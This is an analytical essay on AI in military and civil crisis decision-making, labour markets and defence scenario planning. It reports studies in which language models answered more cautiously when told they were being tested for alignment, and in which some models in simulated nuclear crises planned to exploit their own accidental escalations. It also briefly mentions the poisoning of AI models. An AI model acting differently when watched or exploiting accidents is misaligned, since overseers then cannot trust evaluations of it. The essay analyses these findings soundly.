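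An air-defence crew could collect that many radar tracks fairly quickly. No country has fought enough wars to do the same for a decision to invade or retaliate. Even the air-defence data would be lopsided, because nearly all the aircraft a crew tracks in peacetime are harmless. The crew would learn how often the machine raises a false alarm but very little about whether it would detect a real attack. Exercises can supply mock attacks, but the crew's own side designs them, and a real enemy would look for methods the machine had never encountered.

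Past wars are not a reliable test of language models, because the models have been trained on histories of those wars. A model that gives a wise answer about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may be drawing on accounts of how the crisis ended. Developers also replace their leading models every few months, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

Simulated crises are the main alternative, but models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five features, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the exercise with one extra sentence telling the model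 that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. Their apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. Few real tests would be labelled so bluntly, but some models can recognise a test from its content. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence that AI "verifiably" outperforms anyone.

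### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms can far outnumber real ones in attack warning, just as they can in a search for hidden vehicles. If a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of quiet periods, and one period in 10,000 contains an attack, then a million periods would include 100 attacks and 999,900 quiet periods. The system would detect 99 of the attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms.

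- The system detects 99 of the 100 attacks.
- It also raises 9,999 false alarms, which is 1 per cent of 999,900.
- Of its 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 per cent.

If each period lasts an hour, the crew gets a false alarm about every four days and a real attack about every fourteen months. People in that position learn to ignore the alarm. A machine with authority to retaliate would not learn this unless someone designed it to, and would launch about 100 unprovoked strikes for every real attack it detected.

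If a second system of the same quality had to agree before an alarm was raised, and the two systems' errors were independent, the share of alarms that are correct would rise to nearly half. If both systems use the same satellite or the same AI model, they may make the same mistake, and the second system would then add little.

The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on circumstances outside the system. In a severe crisis, when one period in 100 contains an attack, half of the original system's alarms would be real. Someone has to supply that context. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

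### Intelligence assessment

Intelligence analysts also have to judge whether the reports they combine are independent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Software that finds ten reports with the same claim could count them as ten pieces of evidence even when they all come from one person. If its designers required it to keep track of sources, it could also trace the claim to its origin faster than an analyst could.

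In FOEs 2040, the ministry expects intelligence to become more widely available but harder to use. It warns of noise that opponents create to distract analysts, paralysis from too much data, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. AI can relieve the overload by reading and summarising all the material. But it may make the bias worse, because language models adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe, according to earlier research that Chupilkin cites. A minister who asks for evidence that a rival is preparing to attack could get a fluent case for that conclusion, even though the same material would also support the opposite one.

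The ministry also points out that private suppliers may serve competing sides. If several allies buy assessments from one company, or use the same model to write their own, their agreement will look like confirmation even though it only repeats the same judgement. Such mistakes can last for years, because an intelligence service often learns what an opponent intended late or never.

### Language models in simulated crises

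Researchers began testing language models as national leaders soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in fourteen-turn simulations. In each simulation, a single model played eight invented nations, which could choose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The models are long obsolete, and one of them lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

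The effect was also easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt the game with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. And if fewer than fifty words can make a model much more cautious, a careless or aggressive user can presumably make it less so.

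In the most elaborate of these experiments, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Battlefield nuclear weapons were used in 64 to 86 per cent of games, depending on the model. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model ever used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

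Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The sample was also small, at 21 games, nine of them without a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues got very different results with a simpler method. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and gave them to eight models as multiple-choice questions, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but chose to use them in under 2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per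 cent of its games in Payne's experiment.

Part of the gap comes from counting by turn rather than by game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over a game. The rest probably reflects the set-up, because Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, in a contest that one side had to win. Both figures depend more on the experiments than on the AI, so neither is a reliable general rate at which AI "goes nuclear".

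Inconsistent advice may be a bigger problem for commanders than aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Answers also varied with the country the model was advising, with nuclear options making up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. A difference between languages is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

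### Comparing models with people

None of these results shows that a model is more dangerous than a human leader, because the experiments had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions respectively.

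The simulated teams also imitated human players poorly. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the simulated players did. The simulated discussions had what the researchers call "a farcical harmony". This lack of disagreement is a serious fault in a tool for testing plans, because a staff holds a wargame partly to hear objections.

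Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six of them with groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. Solopova and colleagues interpret the fall as models and people making increasingly different choices as a crisis develops. The fall may also be partly due to the second-round figures leaving out the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement but only one round.

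Agreement with people is also a doubtful standard. The students were not experienced leaders, and even experts have started disastrous wars. A model that disagreed with them might be wiser or more reckless, and a game with no right answers can't show which.

Simulated crises are still useful for finding faults, such as answers that change with the language, the deadline or a single added sentence. A buyer can test a system for these faults before accepting it. But simulations can't give the probability that a real headquarters would escalate, because a real system would have its own instructions, data and safeguards, and its advice would pass through staff officers, lawyers, allies and ministers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so how those people use a machine's advice is the more pressing question.

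### When people trust the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is unjustified rejection of it. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress.

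Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more likely to defer to a machine, although changing an answer is not always a mistake.

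Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier trials, including those where the advice was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the adjusted estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, as a sensible user should.

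Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion much more common than bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right.

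Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the experiment could not prove it, because the public did the task in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets did it in 2025. Identifying aircraft on a screen for a small amount of course credit is also very different from combat. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people catch fewer of a machine's errors when it is nearly always right. The human check on AI may therefore weaken as AI improves and commanders rely on it more. One simple safeguard is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the participants did in both experiments.

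### Whether speed forces delegation

The case for taking people out of the loop depends mainly on speed. In FOEs 2040, the ministry expects decision cycles to fall "from minutes to seconds". If one side's machines can detect, decide and fire in five seconds and the other side waits a minute for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. Each side then has a reason to delegate the decision to machines, even if both would prefer that neither did.

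This argument is already settled for some tasks. A missile flying just above the waves at a kilometre per second may appear over a ship's horizon about 30 kilometres away and arrive half a minute later. Navies have had guns that can engage such missiles automatically since the 1980s. The target is usually easy to recognise and the gun is defending its own ship, neither of which is true of a decision to bomb another country's airfields.

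Speed can also cause the escalation that commanders fear. The ministry warns that AI might misidentify threats and that distrust of AI could lead to premature reactions. When a machine fires by mistake, the other side does not know that the shot was unintended. Payne included this problem in the simulated crises by occasionally replacing a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and telling only that side. This happened in 86 per cent of the games, and some models produced plans to exploit their own accidents.

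Financial markets offer a real example of automated systems reacting to one another. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Automated trading drove much of the fall. Prices began to recover after an exchange in Chicago halted trading in one key contract for five seconds, but two armed forces in a crisis have no outside body that can pause their automated systems in this way.

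Those who resist delegation reply that a slower, better-informed decision can itself be an advantage. Elbaum and Panter note that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down so that calmer judgement can prevail. In October 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers initially favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. After days of argument, Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left both sides time to negotiate.

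AI could give decision-makers more time to think. Suppose a government has an hour to respond to a warning and its staff need 50 minutes to assemble the facts. If AI does this in five minutes, ministers have 55 minutes to think instead of ten. But commanders can also use the time saved to act faster, and so far they seem to have done so. According to Kahn and colleagues, AI was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

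The reply is weaker where the first strike could be decisive, because a government that expects to lose its forces in ten minutes doesn't have an hour for discussion. Planners can change that condition with missile submarines at sea, dispersed aircraft and spare command posts, which let a government absorb an attack and decide afterwards. Speed therefore forces delegation in close defence against fast weapons, and much less often in decisions about whether to fight. For cases in between, a capability developer should ask whether money would do more good spent on surviving the first few minutes than on reacting within them.

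### Civil emergencies

Governments also make urgent decisions about fires, floods and epidemics, and AI can help with the same steps, from combining sensor data to proposing evacuations. The experimental evidence is limited. In the wildfire exercise that Solopova and colleagues used, participants represented bodies such as the US federal emergency agency, the American Red Cross and a power company. The models agreed with the students more often in this exercise than in the three geopolitical crises, perhaps because everyone wanted roughly the same outcome. Their agreement doesn't show that either group chose well.

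An AI's effect on decisions is much easier to verify in common emergencies than in war. Fires and floods happen every year, so an agency can build up hundreds of records of what the AI advised, what officials did and what followed. There is also no enemy trying to deceive the sensors. False alarms are still a problem, because people who have evacuated twice for nothing may stay at home the third time, but the agency can measure this effect and adjust the warning threshold.

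A government could learn from this experience how its officials respond to machine advice, including whether they notice when it is wrong and whether they still ask for other options. It would learn much less about how the AI would perform against an enemy trying to mislead it.

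## Judging the effect on society, the economy and the state

How well a government copes with an emergency or a war also depends on its society. Armed forces get their recruits, money and equipment from civilian life, and in a democracy they need public consent to fight. An opponent can attack all of these without fighting the armed forces. In *The NextGen Information Environment*, a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (2026) warn that adversaries already use new technologies to target the citizens of member states. Defence analysts therefore study jobs, incomes and public trust, although defence ministries control almost none of them.

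In GST 7, the UK Ministry of Defence expects economies to become more automated and more dependent on AI, large companies to gain power, and inequality and political polarisation to grow. It thinks AI will probably raise global output but could cause widespread unemployment in some countries.

The ministry takes its timing from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, which gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. That puts the date at 2061, after the period the study covers. The newer survey by Grace and colleagues, published eight months before GST 7, gave 2047, which falls within that period. A planner who relied on the older figure could reasonably have left the most disruptive possibility out of a plan for 2055.

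### Jobs and young workers

When AI does part of a job, an employer can use the time saved to produce more or to employ fewer people. Dismissing staff is expensive and unpopular, so employers often cut hiring first, which hurts people looking for their first job.

US payroll records fit this pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined data on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

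The 19 per cent in The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* is a gap between two groups of young workers, not a fall in employment of that size. According to the article, the number of young people in the more exposed jobs fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in other jobs rose by 10 per cent. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19 per cent. About half of the gap comes from growth in the other jobs. The gap has widened from 13 per cent a year earlier.

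In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar change in hiring in France. The South Korean, British and call-centre figures in the table below come from IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*.

| Group | What the data show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| US workers aged 22–25 | A 19% employment gap in exposed occupations | Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and it shrinks once researchers allow for education |
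| Young people in France | Permanent hires fell more in exposed occupations after late 2022 | Fewer employees were leaving, so fewer posts came free |
| South Koreans aged 15–29 | Employment fell by 285,000 in four years, 94% of it in highly exposed industries | The number of young Koreans was falling too |
| UK jobseekers aged 16–24 | Unemployment rose from 14.2% to 16.4% in a year | Payroll taxes and the minimum wage had gone up |
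| US call-centre staff | Employment was 39% below its earlier trend | Companies had also moved work abroad |

In South Korea, young people lost jobs in the industries exposed to AI, while employment of people in their fifties rose by 173,000 in the same industries. A general slump in those industries would probably have hurt both groups. An ageing population explains part of the shift, but not why nearly all the losses among the young were in exposed industries. AI is therefore a plausible cause of some of the fall in entry-level hiring, though none of these studies shows how much. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their results descriptive, not causal.

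### Broad displacement or slow adjustment

Economists who expect a slow adjustment can cite unemployment data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey and found that the summer of 2026 was not unusually bad for new graduates, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had not started looking. This is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a hospital adds to the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment.

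Few workers report losing a job to AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said they had lost one this way since 2023. About 6 per cent had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. Three per cent of the US workforce is around five million people, but American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million in an ordinary year. The survey also can't measure how many jobs employers decided not to advertise.

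The AI boom has also created manual work. US factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both cut jobs in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Data-centre construction was one reason, and many of these jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

The overall unemployment rate could hide weak demand for workers for some time. The US rate fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, but 178,000 people left the workforce that month, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). With many people retiring and fewer immigrants arriving, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep the rate steady.

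The argument that AI will displace workers broadly is mostly about the coming years. AI agents improved so quickly in late 2025 and 2026 that even data from the summer of 2026 reflect only a few months of use of the improved agents. Companies also take time to reorganise around a new tool, so the absence of job losses in those months is weak evidence about the next five years.

AI's effect on employment depends heavily on how quickly it displaces workers. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* cites an estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs while companies adopt it, or about ten million jobs in the United States. Spread over ten years, those losses would add only about 5 per cent to normal layoffs, and new work could replace much of the loss. If they happened within two years, they would exceed the 8.7 million jobs that the country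 lost in the slump after 2008.

Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that the economy as a whole is adjusting slowly, with real damage to some entry-level work. But this evidence comes from a period when AI could do parts of most office jobs and all of very few, so it is a poor guide to what employers would do with systems that could replace an experienced worker.

### Who receives the gains

AI could also change how a country divides its income, even if most people keep their jobs. The labour share is the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so it falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour. If output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year and hourly pay by 1.2 per cent, both after inflation, a labour share of 53 per cent would fall to about 48 per cent in ten years.

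The US labour share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of all US income, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

AI cannot have caused most of the fall in US workers' share of national income. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least nine of the thirteen lost percentage points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026).

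The same caution applies to productivity. US output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, close to the average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

Economists disagree about what lowered the labour share. Brent Neiman blames technology in general in *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*. He and his colleagues found that the share had fallen in countries with strong unions as well as in those with weak ones, and that it generally fell most where the price of computing equipment dropped fastest. If he is right, AI would extend an old trend, and breaking up large companies would do little to reverse it.

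Part of the fall in the labor share may be due to accounting. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the blogger econjared cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline since 2000 to business owners reclassifying their pay as profit to reduce their taxes.

The strongest evidence of growing corporate power is how much a few companies can spend. In *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, McGeever put four technology companies' AI spending plans for 2026 at about $650 billion. By October, four of the largest planned up to $740 billion of capital spending, according to *Fortune*, roughly eight times the UK's defence budget. Some of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England warned in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that AI financing was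 becoming so complex and circular that trouble at one company could spread to others.

GST 7 exaggerates corporate power when it ranks companies by market value alongside countries by annual output, which puts Apple just below France. Market value is the price investors put on all of a company's future profits, so the two figures aren't comparable. Apple's sales in 2023 were about $383 billion, or around a seventh of French output.

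Dependence on a few suppliers is a more concrete danger. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers and disrupted flights in many countries. An economy that relied on two or three AI models would risk the same kind of failure across far more of its work. Companies that had stopped training junior staff would also have fewer people who could take over the work.

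### Disinformation, trust and consent

False information can spoil a commander's decision, and it can also weaken public support for a war or for the taxes that pay for defence. AI makes false information cheaper to produce and lets one operator hold thousands of personal conversations at once. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people's attention.

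Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili also warn that opponents are "poisoning" Western AI models by planting false material for them to learn from. The size of this effect is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. A later academic study found false claims in only about 5 per cent of answers, mainly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. If that study is right, publishing accurate information on neglected subjects would be an inexpensive defence.

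Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili expect people to lose faith in institutions and perhaps to trust AI more than human experts, but they also say that parts of society might stop trusting AI. Both forecasts come from expert meetings held in 2025, and together they would fit almost any outcome. Trust in many Western governments had also fallen long before chatbots existed, so an analyst would need other evidence to attribute a further decline to AI.

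Attitudes to AI differ widely among allies. In a survey of 25 countries in 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The question was not about defence, but such large differences suggest that a use of AI accepted by one ally's voters could cause a political crisis in another.

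### A state that sees more and can afford less

GST 7 describes the "weakening abilities and strengthening roles of states" as one of five contradictions that will shape the future. During the pandemic, governments took on more responsibility, and digital tools gave them new ways to deliver services and monitor people. Meanwhile, ageing populations were raising the cost of health care and pensions and reducing the number of taxpayers. AI could sharpen this contradiction, because it helps far more with administration and surveillance than with those costs.

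Surveillance used to need many people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. Software can now do much of the watching, listening and reading. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition and made 962 arrests, with ten false alerts by its own count. The same tools can find a wanted criminal or identify everyone at a protest, depending on who is on the watchlist.

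Better surveillance could keep an unpopular rival government in power for longer, so a planner should be slower to assume that it will collapse. But people who know they are being watched hide their opinions, which may leave their rulers more confident and worse informed.

There is less evidence that AI improves public services. In late 2024, 20,000 UK civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Newer systems can do much more, but officials still have to redesign the work around them.

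Even large savings in administration would not cover the cost of an ageing population. The UK spends about £145 billion a year on the state pension, whereas it would save a few billion pounds if AI did a fifth of the civil service's work. A government that used AI to monitor its citizens more closely than ever could still struggle to pay for their care.

### From falling births to technical posts

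An ageing population also leaves armed forces with fewer people to recruit. Planners can forecast this decline unusually reliably, because most of the recruits of the late 2030s have already been born. The UK had about 813,000 births in 2012 and 657,000 in 2023, so, leaving migration aside, it will have about a fifth fewer 18-year-olds in 2041 than in 2030.

The table shows the effect on a hypothetical force of 140,000 people if the proportion of young people who join stays the same. Members serve for ten years on average, so the force needs 14,000 recruits a year. In the last column, automation removes 15 per cent of all posts, but the technical share of the remaining posts rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

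| | Today | Fewer young people | Fewer young people, more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people reaching 18 each year | 800,000 | 650,000 | 650,000 |
| Posts | 140,000 | 140,000 | 119,000 |
| Recruits needed each year | 14,000 | 14,000 | 11,900 |
| Recruits who join | 14,000 | 11,375 | 11,375 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2,625 | 525 |
| Technical recruits needed | 2,800 | 2,800 | 3,570 |

Automation removes most of the overall shortfall but makes the technical one worse, so a capability developer who looked only at total numbers would wrongly think the problem nearly solved. It raises the share of each year's 18-year-olds needed for technical posts from 0.35 to 0.55 per cent. If technicians leave after seven years because companies pay them more, the force needs 5,100 technical recruits a year, almost twice as many as today.

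The weakest assumption is that automation cuts jobs at all. Large drones such as the American Reaper carry no crew but need many people on the ground to fly, repair and support them. AI may reduce the number needed per drone, but a force that buys more drones could still need as many people as before.

Armed forces usually find it easier to recruit when young people have fewer alternatives, so a poor market for entry-level jobs would help them. Some graduates whom software companies no longer hire might join. But if AI can write code for those companies, it can also do so for the armed forces. The remaining technical posts may need people who can test, secure and repair systems, often in the field, and those people would also be in demand elsewhere.

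### If growth is fast

AI could also make defence easier to afford by speeding up economic growth. Suppose a country with an economy of £3 trillion spends 2.5 per cent of it, or £75 billion, on defence. After fifteen years of growth at 1.5 per cent a year, the same percentage would provide about £94 billion in today's prices. If AI raised growth to 3 per cent a year, that percentage would provide about £117 billion, or £23 billion a year more.

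A falling labour share would offset only a little of this. If a government collects 30 per cent of income from work and 20 per cent of income from capital, a shift of ten percentage points of national income from workers to owners cuts its revenue by about 4 per cent. Three years of the faster growth would make up the loss, provided the government can still tax the owners and their profits. GST 7 warns that it may not be able to, because companies can move data and intellectual property across borders much more easily than factories.

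Interest rates could matter more. The Los Angeles Times reported a yield of just over 5 per cent on ten-year US government bonds in December 2026. For a government whose debt equals its country's annual output, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs 1 per cent of that output a year, which in this example is £30 billion, more than the whole gain to the defence budget. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could help push rates up years before the growth from AI arrives.

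Some of the extra money would also go on pay, because armed forces have to compete with civilian employers who may be raising wages. A rival whose economy grew just as fast could increase its own defence spending by the same proportion.

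## Ranking uncertainties and building scenarios

AI's effect on growth, jobs or military power depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how fast it will improve and who will control the best systems. Planners can't study every combination, so they usually rank the uncertainties, write a few scenarios around the most important ones, and test their plans against each. If AI appears in the ranking only in vague terms, it will hardly vary between scenarios, and planners will never test their plans against a future in which it develops unexpectedly fast or slowly.

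### Plotting impact against uncertainty

An impact-uncertainty plot rates each trend on how much it would matter and how unsure the staff are about the form it will take. In *GST 7*, the ministry plotted its 22 trends, with impact on global security along the bottom and uncertainty up the side. It based the positions on its own research and the views of its network of foresight practitioners. The axes run from "lower" to "high" without numbers, and the ministry acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

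A high-impact trend that is nearly certain belongs in every plan. If a high-impact trend could take several forms, staff need scenarios, because a single plan might suit only one of those forms. They can usually leave low-impact trends to routine monitoring.

Two of the 22 trends directly concern AI. Trend 8 is that societies and economies will become more automated and more dependent on AI. Trend 9 is that companies and states will compete harder for a technological edge. There is little doubt about the direction of either trend, since AI use and competition over AI had already grown substantially by 2026. But planners don't know how far trend 8 will go or who will win the competition in trend 9, and the wording of the trends doesn't cover either question.

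A single point on the plot therefore has to represent very different futures. Suppose the staff rate the impact of AI dependence from 1 to 5, and see a 50 per cent chance of a 2, a 30 per cent chance of a 3 and a 20 per cent chance of a 5. The average is 2.9, so trend 8 would appear near the middle of the plot, and the plot would not show the 20 per cent chance of the largest possible impact. The staff could avoid this by splitting the trend into AI as a widely used tool and AI that does most intellectual work. The second would go in the corner for high impact and high uncertainty, where planners look first.

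### Scoring how trends affect one another

The plot also treats each trend separately, although some trends matter mainly because they drive others. The ministry therefore added a cross-impact analysis, in which staff judge how strongly each trend influences each of the others. *GST 7* shows the result as a ring of 22 trends, with thick lines for high influence and thinner ones for medium. The ministry left out the weaker links because almost every trend affects almost every other.

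The small example below illustrates the method with invented scores, from 0 for no influence to 3 for strong influence. Each row shows how much one trend affects the others.

| Influence of | on AI dependence | on power competition | on inequality | on corporate power | Total exerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dependence | – | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Power competition | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Inequality | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
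| Corporate power | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Total received | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 21 |

AI dependence has the highest total for influence, which might lead a planner to give it the most attention, but its lead depends on a disputable score of 3 for its effect on inequality. Most of the fall in American workers' share of income happened before modern AI existed, and someone who gives that evidence more weight than forecasts of future job losses might score the effect at 1. AI dependence's total would then fall to 6, level with corporate power. Corporate power would rank first if any score in its row were also one point higher.

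The totals also leave out indirect effects. Power competition strongly affects AI dependence, which strongly affects inequality, and an analyst can score that route by multiplying the two steps (3 × 3 = 9). Adding up every two-step route from one trend to another, with the original scores, gives 24 for power competition, 21 for corporate power, 19 for AI dependence and 8 for inequality. AI dependence drops from first place to third because rival states and large companies drive it. Analysts who want early warning of a change in AI should therefore watch government rivalry and company investment as well as the technology.

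The multiplication assumes that a score of 3 means three times as much influence as a score of 1, which nobody has measured. A full matrix of 22 trends also has 462 scores to settle, which takes more than fifteen hours at two minutes each, and tired staff will probably agree too quickly. Publishing the scores, with a range for the disputed ones, would help readers see which parts of the ranking stay the same across those ranges.

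### One trend, or a change in the speed of the others

AI might not belong on the list as a trend. In FOEs 2040, the UK Ministry of Defence expects technological developments to influence "the speed and direction of change across all drivers". If that is true of AI, its main effect will be on how soon the other trends start to matter to defence.

The list of trends in *GST 7* gives a rough test of this idea.

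| Likely effect of faster AI progress | Trends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds them up | Corporate power, the capabilities of extremists and criminals, demand for energy, competition over technology | AI needs a great deal of capital and electricity, and it makes skills cheaper |
| Could speed them up or slow them down | Inequality, polarisation, the move away from fossil fuels, the growth of Asia's middle class | The outcome depends on who owns AI and what they use it for |
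| Changes them little before 2055 | Ageing, slower population growth, rising sea levels | Most of the adults of 2055 have already been born, and the oceans respond slowly to past warming |

AI could change the pace of many trends, though not all, and the effect on a long plan could be large. Suppose a change that began in 2025 would normally take thirty years. If AI doubles the pace after five years, the remaining twenty-five years of change take twelve and a half, and the conditions expected in 2055 arrive in about 2042. A ship designed for the 2050s would face those conditions in the first half of its service life.

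Analysts should speed up some trends more than others, because much of the danger comes from trends moving at different speeds, such as when criminals acquire new tools in months but parliaments take years to pass laws. Trend 8 still usefully describes how widely people use AI, but analysts should add the pace of AI progress as a separate variable, then work through the other trends at two or three speeds.

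### Five pathways and the big questions

The ministry instead built its scenarios around international politics. *GST 7* has five pathways, which it calls fictitious but plausible:

1. Existential threats push states into a new multilateral accommodation.
2. The current system endures in a multipolar world.
3. Spheres of influence change.
4. Competition and decoupling lead to conflict and a deglobalised world.
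5. Incremental instability leads to a new networked order.

This is a sensible choice for a defence ministry, since alliances and enemies affect nearly everything it buys. The balance of power and the state of the international system distinguish the pathways, though technology can also differ between them.

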